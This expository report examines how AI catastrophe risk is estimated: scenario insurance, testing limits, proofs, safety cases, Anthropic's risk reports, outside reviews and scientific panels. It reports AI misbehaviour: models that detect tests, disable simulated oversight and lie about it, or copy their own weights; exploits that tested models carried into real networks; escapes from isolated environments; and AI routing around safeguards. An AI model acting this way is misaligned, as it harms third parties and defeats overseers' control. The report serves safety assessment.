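Under one proposal, a team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. An agency publishes the story with the estimates, and the process starts again with a new story. One of the proposal's examples describes a terrorist who uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway.

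They took the idea from the US terrorism insurance programme, which gives insurers invented attacks to assess. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. and scatters radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. Insurers must estimate the property damage, lost business and medical claims. The precedent is only partial, because insurers in this exercise mainly estimate the size of the losses. Estimating how often an attack will happen is harder, and the underwriters would have little evidence to use.

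The calculation multiplies the yearly rate of each kind of disaster by its average cost and adds the results. An event that happens once in 500 years and costs $100 billion adds $200 million a year to the total. If the event is unprecedented and an analyst who relies on past events has only a one-in-four chance of including it, the analyst will leave out an average of $150 million of that.

Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is the best part of the design. A vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is, and an underwriter who did not write it has less reason to defend it. Carpenter and colleagues show that this benefit disappears if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, and that the process could then lead a regulator to ban something for no good reason.

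The model also assumes that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero. Insurers learn to correct such errors by paying claims, but these imaginary events produce no claims, so a bias the underwriters share could last indefinitely. The probability of a bomb going off at a particular corner, at a particular hour and in a particular wind is close to zero, so underwriters must decide how broad a class of attacks each story represents. If two classes overlap, the total counts some losses twice.

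The total leaves out disasters that nobody has imagined, however many stories the team writes. Carpenter and colleagues add that working through a long list may make people overconfident about what the list leaves out.

### Misuse and loss of control

The workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* brought together 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They did not settle on a best type of model. Many of the difficulties they identified apply to every method described so far.

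Most current models treat their inputs as independent. But an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so the chances of success at different stages of an attack tend to rise together. Five inputs have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45. Modelling all of those links adds more numbers that somebody has to guess. Participants therefore doubted that a more detailed model is always better when data are scarce.

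Incomplete coverage is a more serious problem for anyone who wants an upper bound. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that includes only some of the ways to cause harm may in effect give a lower bound on the total risk. Such a model can still help a company decide which safeguard to improve, but a regulator cannot use a lower bound, however precise, to establish that the risk is below a limit.

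Analysts cannot check these models against records of the catastrophes they describe, as they can with flood models. To judge whether a model is reliable, they can instead vary each input to see whether the conclusion holds, or compare several models built on different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same safeguard first, which is often enough for a decision. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models share data or experts. Some teams now use language models in place of scarce experts, but the workshop report warns that this is circular, because the systems supplying the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed.

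These problems are manageable for misuse with known steps. Cybersecurity specialists have a detailed public catalogue of attack techniques, called MITRE ATT&CK, and records of real incidents. Researchers can also test part of a risk model by giving novices access to an AI system and measuring how much better they do at a hacking task. If the model predicted that their performance would double and it improved by only a tenth, researchers can correct that step. The evidence goes out of date quickly because attackers and defenders both adapt, and it will become harder to measure what AI adds as attacks without AI become rare. Still, a step-by-step model can give a useful estimate of marginal risk for a familiar type of cyberattack. Biological misuse is harder to model because the report found no equivalent catalogue of steps and real attacks are far rarer.

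The models do worst on loss of control, because the modeller has no catalogue of steps or historical case to copy and has to invent the structure as well as the numbers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says an assessment would have to measure both whether a system has the abilities to undermine human control and how often it would use them against its developers' wishes. Tests can provide some evidence about abilities, but how often a system would use them is much harder to estimate, because it may behave differently when it recognises a test. The workshop's participants were already worried about this.

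A system trying to escape control would also choose its route in response to the safeguards, whereas a reactor pump fails at the same rate whether or not it appears on a fault tree. If a capable AI finds one path blocked, it can look for another, including one the modeller left out. Blocking a path might then cut the calculated risk by 90% but the real risk by very little.

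## Testing, proof and safety cases for AI systems

Tests can replace some of the guesses in a risk model with measurements. But by the 3/n rule, a system must complete about three million tasks without a failure before testers can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million tasks. If it fails once, they need about 4.7 million tasks in total.

Software is easy to copy, so running this many tests is sometimes practical. A thousand copies that each finish a task every minute would complete three million tasks in 50 hours. But AI agents now do tasks that take hours or days, and at one day per task, a thousand copies would need more than eight years. The count also means little unless the tasks are independent and resemble real use, the system stays the same, and somebody notices every failure.

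### Older results from aviation software

Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's flight controls to occur less than about once in a billion flying hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could confirm such a rate. Under the 3/n rule, confirming it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one computer or 34 years for 10,000 computers running at once.

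Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate it, but the extrapolation has to go far beyond the data. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If two versions each failed once in 10,000 hours and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 100 million hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested the independence assumption in 1986 with 27 versions of one program, written separately by students at two universities. On a million test inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because different programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult.

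Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached the same conclusion in 1993 by a different route. Suppose an engineer starts with almost no opinion about a system's failure rate and then watches it run for t hours without a failure. The chance that it survives another s hours is roughly

t / (t + s)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. To put the chance of failure in the next hour at one in a billion, an engineer would need about a billion hours without failure. Anyone who claims that figure after a much shorter test must already have been nearly convinced of it, and has to justify that earlier belief with other evidence.

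### Why AI systems strain the assumptions

Aviation software stays the same between updates, but AI companies release new models every few months, and an old model's clean record applies to the new one only if the two behave alike. Anthropic treats continuity between models as evidence, and its *Risk Report* (2026) from February has an appendix on how closely Claude Opus 4.6 resembled its predecessors. This is reasonable for small changes, but the company's August report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

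It is also hard to draw a representative sample of how people use a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such a system's capabilities depend on its prompts, tools and surrounding software, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse it. Suppose 1% of real use is of a kind the tests omit, and the model fails in one of every thousand such uses. The overall failure rate is then at least one in 100,000, ten times the one-in-a-million rate that three million clean tests appeared to rule out.

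Graders count any failure they miss as a success. If they catch only half of all failures, three million apparently clean tasks support an upper bound on the failure rate of two in a million instead of one in a million. The correction is simple when the share of failures that graders catch is known, but nobody knows that share for subtle failures, such as a deliberately weakened piece of safety research.

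The most doubtful assumption in testing AI systems is that a system behaves the same way in a test as elsewhere. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them, so repeating the test thousands of times would only have confirmed the wrong answer. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a language model can learn from its training what tests tend to look like without anyone intending it.

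Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety the more likely a dangerous model is to pass it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous tendency, and a safe model would always pass the safety tests. If a dangerous model would pass half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. If a dangerous model would recognise every test and behave well in it, a pass leaves the chance at 10%, however many tests there are.

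### Proofs about a model of the world

A proof can cover every case at once, including those that nobody would think to test. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposed using proofs to obtain bounds that testing cannot supply. Their approach has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
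- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls the valve on a water tank with a capacity of 100 units. According to the world model, at most 2 units enter the tank each minute, and an open valve releases 3. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The verifier proves that the system opens the valve whenever the level is above 90. From 90 or below, the level can reach at most 92 in the next minute, and above 90 it falls by at least 1 unit a minute. A tank that starts at 90 or below therefore never goes above 92.

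Now suppose a storm sends in 5 units a minute. The level can rise from 90 to 95 before the valve opens and then keeps rising by 2 a minute, so the tank overflows within about four minutes. The proof is correct, but it applies to a tank with a smaller inflow.

The verifier can also prove that harm is improbable rather than impossible. If the world model assigns a one-in-a-million probability each year to a storm large enough to overflow the tank, the verifier can prove that the tank's yearly probability of overflowing is no higher than that. The proof is rigorous, but the one-in-a-million figure depends on someone's estimate of how often such storms occur.

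In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, some serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions about the surrounding software and from mistakes in the specifications and verification tools, and none were in the protocols at the centre of the proofs. This is good evidence that verification works on the part it covers, and that the remaining risk is concentrated in what the proofs rely on.

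The gap between what a proof covers and what could happen in the real world is much wider for advanced AI. A world model of everything a general-purpose system might do would have to include people, markets and other AI systems, and it could leave out something important, as the list of nuclear reactions in LA-602 could have. Nobody has an accepted way to write "no serious harm" as mathematics either. Better automated theorem proving helps with the verifier but solves neither problem.

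Supporters of the approach reply that a written world model at least lets critics challenge its assumptions one by one, which nobody can do with assumptions hidden in a neural network. The reply is convincing for narrow tasks with well-understood physics, such as running a power plant, but much less so for an AI system that talks to millions of people.

### Bengio's bound on harm

Bengio has worked on a version that does not require one correct world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which he wrote with Michael Cohen and others in 2024, considers many rival hypotheses about how the world works. Each has a weight, which rises when the hypothesis predicts the data well and falls when it predicts them badly. Before an AI system acts, a separate program asks how likely the action would be to cause harm under each hypothesis. Here is a made-up case:

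| Hypothesis | Weight after the evidence | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.001% |
| B | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.1% | 30% |

The best single estimate is the weighted average, about 0.04%. The cautious method instead uses the most alarming hypothesis that is still plausible. If a weight of 0.1% counts as plausible, the bound is 30% and the program blocks the action.

One result in this theory explains why the cautious figure can be an upper bound. Suppose the true hypothesis is on the list and starts with weight w. Unlucky data can count against it, but the chance that its weight ever falls below δ × w is at most δ. If it starts at one in a thousand and δ is 1%, there is at least a 99% chance that its weight never falls below one in 100,000. So, with 99% confidence, the highest probability of harm among all hypotheses above that weight is at least as high as the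 true probability, and finding it doesn't require knowing which hypothesis is true.

If the program keeps every hypothesis above one in 100,000, a single far-fetched one can block a harmless action, and a program that blocks nearly everything is useless. Raising the cut-off lets more actions through but risks discarding the true hypothesis. The guarantee also requires the list to contain the true hypothesis, or one close enough to it, so it doesn't cover a danger nobody imagined, as with the tank. No computer can weigh every hypothesis about the world, so a practical version would have to approximate the weights with a neural network, whose errors the theorem does not cover. The paper presents these as open problems. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to build AI systems along these lines.

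### How a safety case works

Neither testing nor proof is likely to establish by itself that an advanced AI system is safe. A safety case combines them with other evidence in a single written argument. Nuclear power, railways and the British armed forces have used safety cases for decades. A simple one for an AI model might run as follows, with invented results:

- **Claim:** releasing the model will not enable unskilled criminals to break into a hospital's computer network.
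- **Argument:** such an attack has several stages, one of them is beyond unskilled people, and the model cannot do it for them.
- **Evidence:** the model failed all 200 test tasks from that stage, and 30 novices who used it did no better than 30 who did not.
- **Confidence:** how sure the authors are that the evidence and the argument support the claim.

By the 3/n rule, 200 failures without a success mean that the model succeeds at less than about 1.5% of tasks like those. This bound is not enough on its own to support the argument, which could still fail for reasons that safety engineers call "defeaters". Criminals might get more out of the model than the testers did, the tests might not resemble a real hospital, or an attacker might find a route that avoids the difficult stage.

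The authors could put a probability on each of these doubts. Say they are 95% sure that every attack needs the difficult stage, 90% sure that the tests are realistic, 90% sure that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and 99% sure that they scored the results correctly. If each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 76%

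Four fairly confident judgements thus leave about a one-in-four chance that the argument is unsound, though the claim may still be true.

Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and David Wright worked out in 2007 how demanding this becomes for small probabilities. Suppose a case establishes that a system fails less often than p, and there is a probability x that the case is wrong. In the worst case, the system always fails if the case is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next use could be as high as

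x + p − xp

An engineer who claims a failure rate of one in 10,000 must be at least 99.91% confident in the claim to guarantee that the chance of failure is below one in 1,000. This is the argument-failure calculation under the most pessimistic assumption, that failure is certain if the argument behind the claim is wrong.

Recent research has tried to produce such confidence figures for AI. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues applied an established safety-case method to the claim that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, though the attempt improved the case by exposing its weak points. They also tried using several language models as a panel of experts to estimate the probability of each basic claim. This makes the estimates easier to repeat, but they can still all contain the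 same mistake.

Engineers in other fields have also struggled to quantify confidence in safety arguments. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 published methods for doing so and, for each one, constructed an example in which it gave an implausible answer. A figure like 76% is therefore best used to find the weakest step in an argument. It is not a reliable measurement for regulators, because nobody has validated the method that produces it.

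A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the previous year, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had set out to document that conclusion.

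### The risk levels that developers publish

Anthropic has published the fullest arguments of this kind of any AI company. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would take harmful actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. In February 2026 the company published its first full risk report, which covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. It expected to issue a new one every three to six months.

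| Date | Risk | Published level |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Harmful autonomous actions by deployed models | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by AI models inside organisations that rely on them | "very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | Rapid automation of research | "very low" |
| February 2026 | Known kinds of chemical and biological weapon | "very low but not negligible" |
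| February 2026 | New kinds of chemical and biological weapon | "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |
| April 2026 | Misalignment of Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for" earlier models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | "low" |
| August 2026 | Rapid automation of research | "low" |

The April rating comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covered a single model. None of these levels has a probability attached. The February report does give one figure, since it counts an increase of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as a very large impact. But it gives no starting likelihood, so the increase could be from 0.2% to 0.3% or from 10% to 15%.

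For each danger, the February report also distinguishes between the risk that Anthropic's systems add to that from other developers (marginal risk) and the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A company could have a small marginal risk merely because its competitors are dangerous, so the second risk matters more to the public.

The August 2026 report sets out its misalignment argument as a safety case with eight main claims. One is that hidden, severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims rest on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and the tests it ran on them. In two of them, such misalignment is "unlikely", and in the other two it is only "somewhat unlikely". Together the four can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably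 independent, but combining them adds much less if, for example, they all depend on the models not recognising tests.

A later claim is that the company's precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. If a reader takes "very unlikely" as a 5% chance that the misalignment exists and "somewhat likely" as a 60% chance that the precautions would work, there is a 2% chance that it exists and the precautions would not prevent a catastrophe. Another fair reading, with 1% and 80%, gives 0.2%. The UN's climate panel avoids some of this confusion by publishing a scale on which "very unlikely" means at most 10%.

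A verbal risk level also combines the size of a risk with confidence in the estimate. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" for misalignment in August, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that recent cybersecurity incidents prompted the change. Raising the level was cautious, but a reader who sees only "low" cannot tell whether the expected risk or the uncertainty increased. An estimate with a range, such as 0.1% with an upper limit of 1%, would show both.

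Other large developers mostly report whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. These reports do not include a probability of catastrophe either.

### Who checks the reports

Two Anthropic employees who had not helped write the pilot report reviewed it, and METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, wrote an external review. METR has since become the main outside reviewer. Its review of the February report found that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research (METR, 2026).

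METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. Such a record is useful evidence against frequent, visible failures but weak evidence about rare ones. A company also cannot use it to decide whether to release a model, because it exists only after release.

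METR's access for its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports has varied a great deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal version of the August report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive private data, and METR could disclose whether the company had removed anything that mattered to its findings. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

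An outside body can also choose what an assessment examines. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, could have requested an external review of Anthropic's August risk report, but the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not. The blogger also finds it odd that the report leaves cyberattacks out of its main categories of risk.

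Reviewers who work from a company's account may miss what the company itself has missed. The February report listed real-time filters among the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in the August report and downgraded its February verdict. The argument may have been sound for the conversations that were filtered, but nobody had checked that the filters covered every conversation.

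### When the simulation was real

The most serious known failure of a safety assumption at Anthropic occurred during its cybersecurity evaluations. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real computer systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth incident, from January.

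All four happened in exercises in which a model has to find a secret piece of data on a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but an outside partner's set-up error had left the connection open. As is usual in such exercises, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products. Safety therefore depended on isolation and, if that failed, on the model realising where it was and stopping.

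The models responded to the real internet in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the two shared a name. It attacked the company in four separate runs.
- An internal research model first concluded that it was inside a copy of the whole internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped. When researchers restarted it from earlier points in the exercise, it usually carried on with the attack.
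- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had withdrawn that explanation. When its researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model, which saw the same outputs without the rest of the exercise, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

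So both lines of defence failed. Anthropic argues that the misbehaviour was narrow, since the models pursued only the tasks they had been given, did not work together and did not hide what they had done. It also says that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, which is very probably true. But isolation can fail in other ways. Nine days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

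In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35%. The figure applies only to this exercise and to this model without its usual safeguards, but a handful of the right tests is enough to discover a failure rate that high.

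Anthropic had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release. It had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Clean results on its other exercises, however many, would not have closed that gap.

The search for incidents was also incomplete. The first scan covered about 141,000 records of past tests and missed the January case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. After finding it, Anthropic searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. By then the February risk report, which was mainly about Opus 4.6, had been public for months. The people who wrote and reviewed the report did not know about the incident, though one incident with an early version might not have changed the rating.

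Anthropic has since built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This was true, so the test cannot show whether they would have stopped on the real internet.

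## How scientific bodies judge claims of AI catastrophe

Most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the United Nations established in 2025. Ministers therefore depend on scientific bodies to assess the evidence on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The experts on these bodies may disagree about the risk by a factor of more than a hundred, but they still have to publish something they can all endorse.

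### How a panel reaches a statement

A panel's mandate limits which questions it may answer. The Brookhaven collider panel reviewed disaster scenarios but said it was not deciding what risk was acceptable. Similarly, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, can describe the effects of a policy but cannot recommend one.

Choosing panel members is difficult because the people who know most about a technology often have a stake in it. A panel can exclude them and lose their knowledge, or include them and make them declare their interests. The IPCC adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review by the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies. A false statement in the IPCC's 2007 report, that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, had helped prompt the review.

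Outside reviewers can catch such mistakes before publication. The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, cited more than 14,000 publications and received about 78,000 comments on its drafts. Government delegates then approved the summary line by line, with authors present to resist changes that the research did not support. This approval makes it hard for a government to disown the summary later, but it also gives every government a chance to soften it.

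### The climate panel's scale

The IPCC has the best-developed method for putting uncertainty into words. Its authors first rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, by judging how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. If confidence is high enough and the evidence supports a number, they can add a likelihood from a fixed scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
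| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The last three terms are upper bounds, so the true probability could be zero.

A fixed scale lets readers see whether the case for a claim has strengthened over time, and roughly by how much. In 2001 the IPCC called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007. In 2013 it used an extra term, "extremely likely" (at least 95%), for human influence as the main cause.

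In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from the 2007 IPCC climate report and asked what probabilities the likelihood terms conveyed. Even with the official scale available, many took "very likely" to mean well under 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%. Their interpretations were closer to the scale when the sentences included the numerical ranges.

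The scale is far too coarse at the low end for extinction risks. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers every probability up to 1%, so it would describe both the collider bound of one in fifty million and a 1% chance of killing eight billion people, which is 80 million expected deaths. The scale could also hide most of the disagreement about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of people with opposed views, the worried group put the risk at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, but both could sign a statement that catastrophe is "unlikely".

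The IPCC's confidence rating is more useful for AI than its likelihood scale. Evidence about losing control of a future AI system is limited and experts disagree about it, so an author following the IPCC's rules would report low confidence and give no likelihood. That rating would describe the state of the evidence and would not imply that the risk is low.

The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea levels would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, which the IPCC considered too poorly understood to include. The report stated that it was not giving an upper bound, but a reader who saw only the range could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case. The 2021 report handled this better. It gave a likely range of about 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100 for very high emissions, and added that a rise approaching 2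 metres could not be ruled out. It assigned low confidence to the higher figure and gave no probability for it. A panel on AI could describe a severe outcome in the same way.

### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

The closest counterpart for AI is the shared scientific assessment that governments requested when they met at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), its second edition, came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who could comment on the drafts but did not have to approve the wording. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers had the final say.

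The report's contributors included people with opposing views. Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, although the two had argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed a draft. Bengio has an interest of his own because he founded LawZero, whose approach resembles one of the remedies the report discusses, AI that predicts without acting as an agent. The report lists his LawZero affiliation on its first page.

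Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They give no probability for this and write that expert opinion "varies greatly", with some experts finding extinction plausible and others thinking that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They use forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute for other questions in the same edition, so they were not against forecasts in general.

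Instead of a number, they trace the disagreement to three questions:

- **Will AI systems have the abilities?** They would need to evade oversight, carry out long plans and survive attempts to shut them down. In laboratory experiments, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In one study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to a new server. But models could not reliably complete other steps needed to spread, such as passing the identity checks of cloud computing companies.
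- **Will they use those abilities against people's wishes?** Somebody could direct a system to do so, or training could give it a goal that nobody intended. In one experiment, an AI agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.
- **Will people deploy them where they can do serious harm?** A system that can run code on cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Competition may push companies to grant such access early.

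These questions resemble the steps in Carlsmith's calculation, but they have no probabilities attached. Someone who thinks extinction implausible can say which question they would answer "no", and a critic can ask for their evidence. Separate questions are more informative than a single average, but "some experts" and "others" could describe an even split or a handful of dissenters. The writers could have reported how many contributors held each view, or rated the evidence on each question separately, as IPCC authors do.

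Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because AI agents lost track of long tasks and could reliably finish only some of the tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. They expected rapid change, noting that the length of task agents could handle had been doubling about every seven months. Agents now do tasks that take people hours or days, so the yearly report was right about the direction of progress, but its evidence about current abilities quickly went out of date.

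They also say that nobody has modelled the possible threats in enough detail or estimated the uncertainty about future abilities, and that it is hard to say how likely a model would have to be to undermine control before safeguards should become compulsory. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) still lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a research priority, and researchers are still working out how to measure this risk, which a published bound would limit.

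### The United Nations panel and the academies

The UN panel works for every member state and has a permanent mandate, unlike the International AI Safety Report. Its founding resolution allows at most two members from any one country or institution and requires members to disclose conflicts of interest. Members serve as individuals. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. Its overlap with the International AI Safety Report makes agreement between the two weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected bodies.

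In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It added that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. The summary gives no probability for any of these claims. "May" excludes only a probability of zero, so the warning is consistent with a risk of one in a million or one in two.

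The panel's rule on agreement encourages such wording. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Broad consensus is easier to reach than unanimity, but readers cannot tell which points members disputed. The panel's mandate allows it to document disagreement, so it could publish the range of members' views in future. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

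National academies have said less about catastrophe. In *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and three other British academies called for systems to reduce both AI's immediate harms and "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". In a post that autumn, the Royal Society (2023) was more reserved, describing the risks dominating news coverage as ones that "may, or may not, emerge", while acknowledging that some of its own Fellows had raised the alarm. The US National Academy of Sciences (2025) summarised a forum it had held with the Royal Society on AI in science, emphasising transparent and reproducible research, ethical use and fair access to the technology.

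### The letter to the Royal Society

On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reports that almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day, and about 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter. The signatories expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development. According to a summary by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts, they wanted the Society to publicly recognise an emergency and use its authority with the government and the media. They did not propose a moratorium or a plan for regulation.

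The mathematicians wrote that within three months, leading models had gone from performing like a strong student in their subject to solving several open research problems. They argued that if AI could advance this fast in mathematics, people should also take seriously the warnings about cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and biological weapons.

Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explains that mathematicians organised the letter because people often dismiss warnings from AI companies as hype or self-interest, whereas mathematicians could see the progress independently. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* accordingly states that no signatory has any significant involvement with AI companies. This rule made the letter more credible but excluded Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, because of his past collaborations with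 the industry. Tao, who had worked closely with the systems the letter was about, supported it and hosted Green's post.

The signatories are well placed to judge how good AI is at mathematics, which is evidence about whether somebody will soon build a very capable system. It is much weaker evidence about whether such a system would escape control or whether people could stop it. Most of the disagreement about extinction is over those two questions, and expertise in number theory gives no special insight into them. It can still be reasonable to call fast progress combined with ignorance about the danger an emergency, but the letter should not count as hundreds of expert estimates of a high probability of extinction.

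Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, links the letter to warnings by AI executives of a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. That figure is similar to Hubinger's personal estimate of more than 10%. So although the letter's evidence about mathematics is independent of AI companies, much of the public discussion around the letter still relied on numbers from people inside those companies.

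On 29 October the Royal Society hosted Mathematics in the Age of AI, a conference convened by Green and Jon Keating of Oxford. About 300 people filled the venue and more than 700 watched online. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* quotes Green's opening remark that there was potential for a golden age, "but much of what we value is under threat". The programme mainly covered the future of mathematics and included technical discussion of number theory. Luckhurst doubts that the signatories had a conference in mind.

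The Society appears not to have declared an emergency or published its own assessment of the risk by early December. Hosting a conference does not commit it to the views of the people who attend. It had also refused a 2023 request from more than 2,500 researchers for a statement about the fossil fuel industry's responsibility for climate change. Research Professional News reports that it thought condemning those companies would "not be appropriate". The mathematicians did not ask the Society to blame anyone, but calling something an emergency also involves a judgement about what people should do. An academy may reasonably want an assessment of the evidence before making that judgement.

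### A question that a panel could answer quickly

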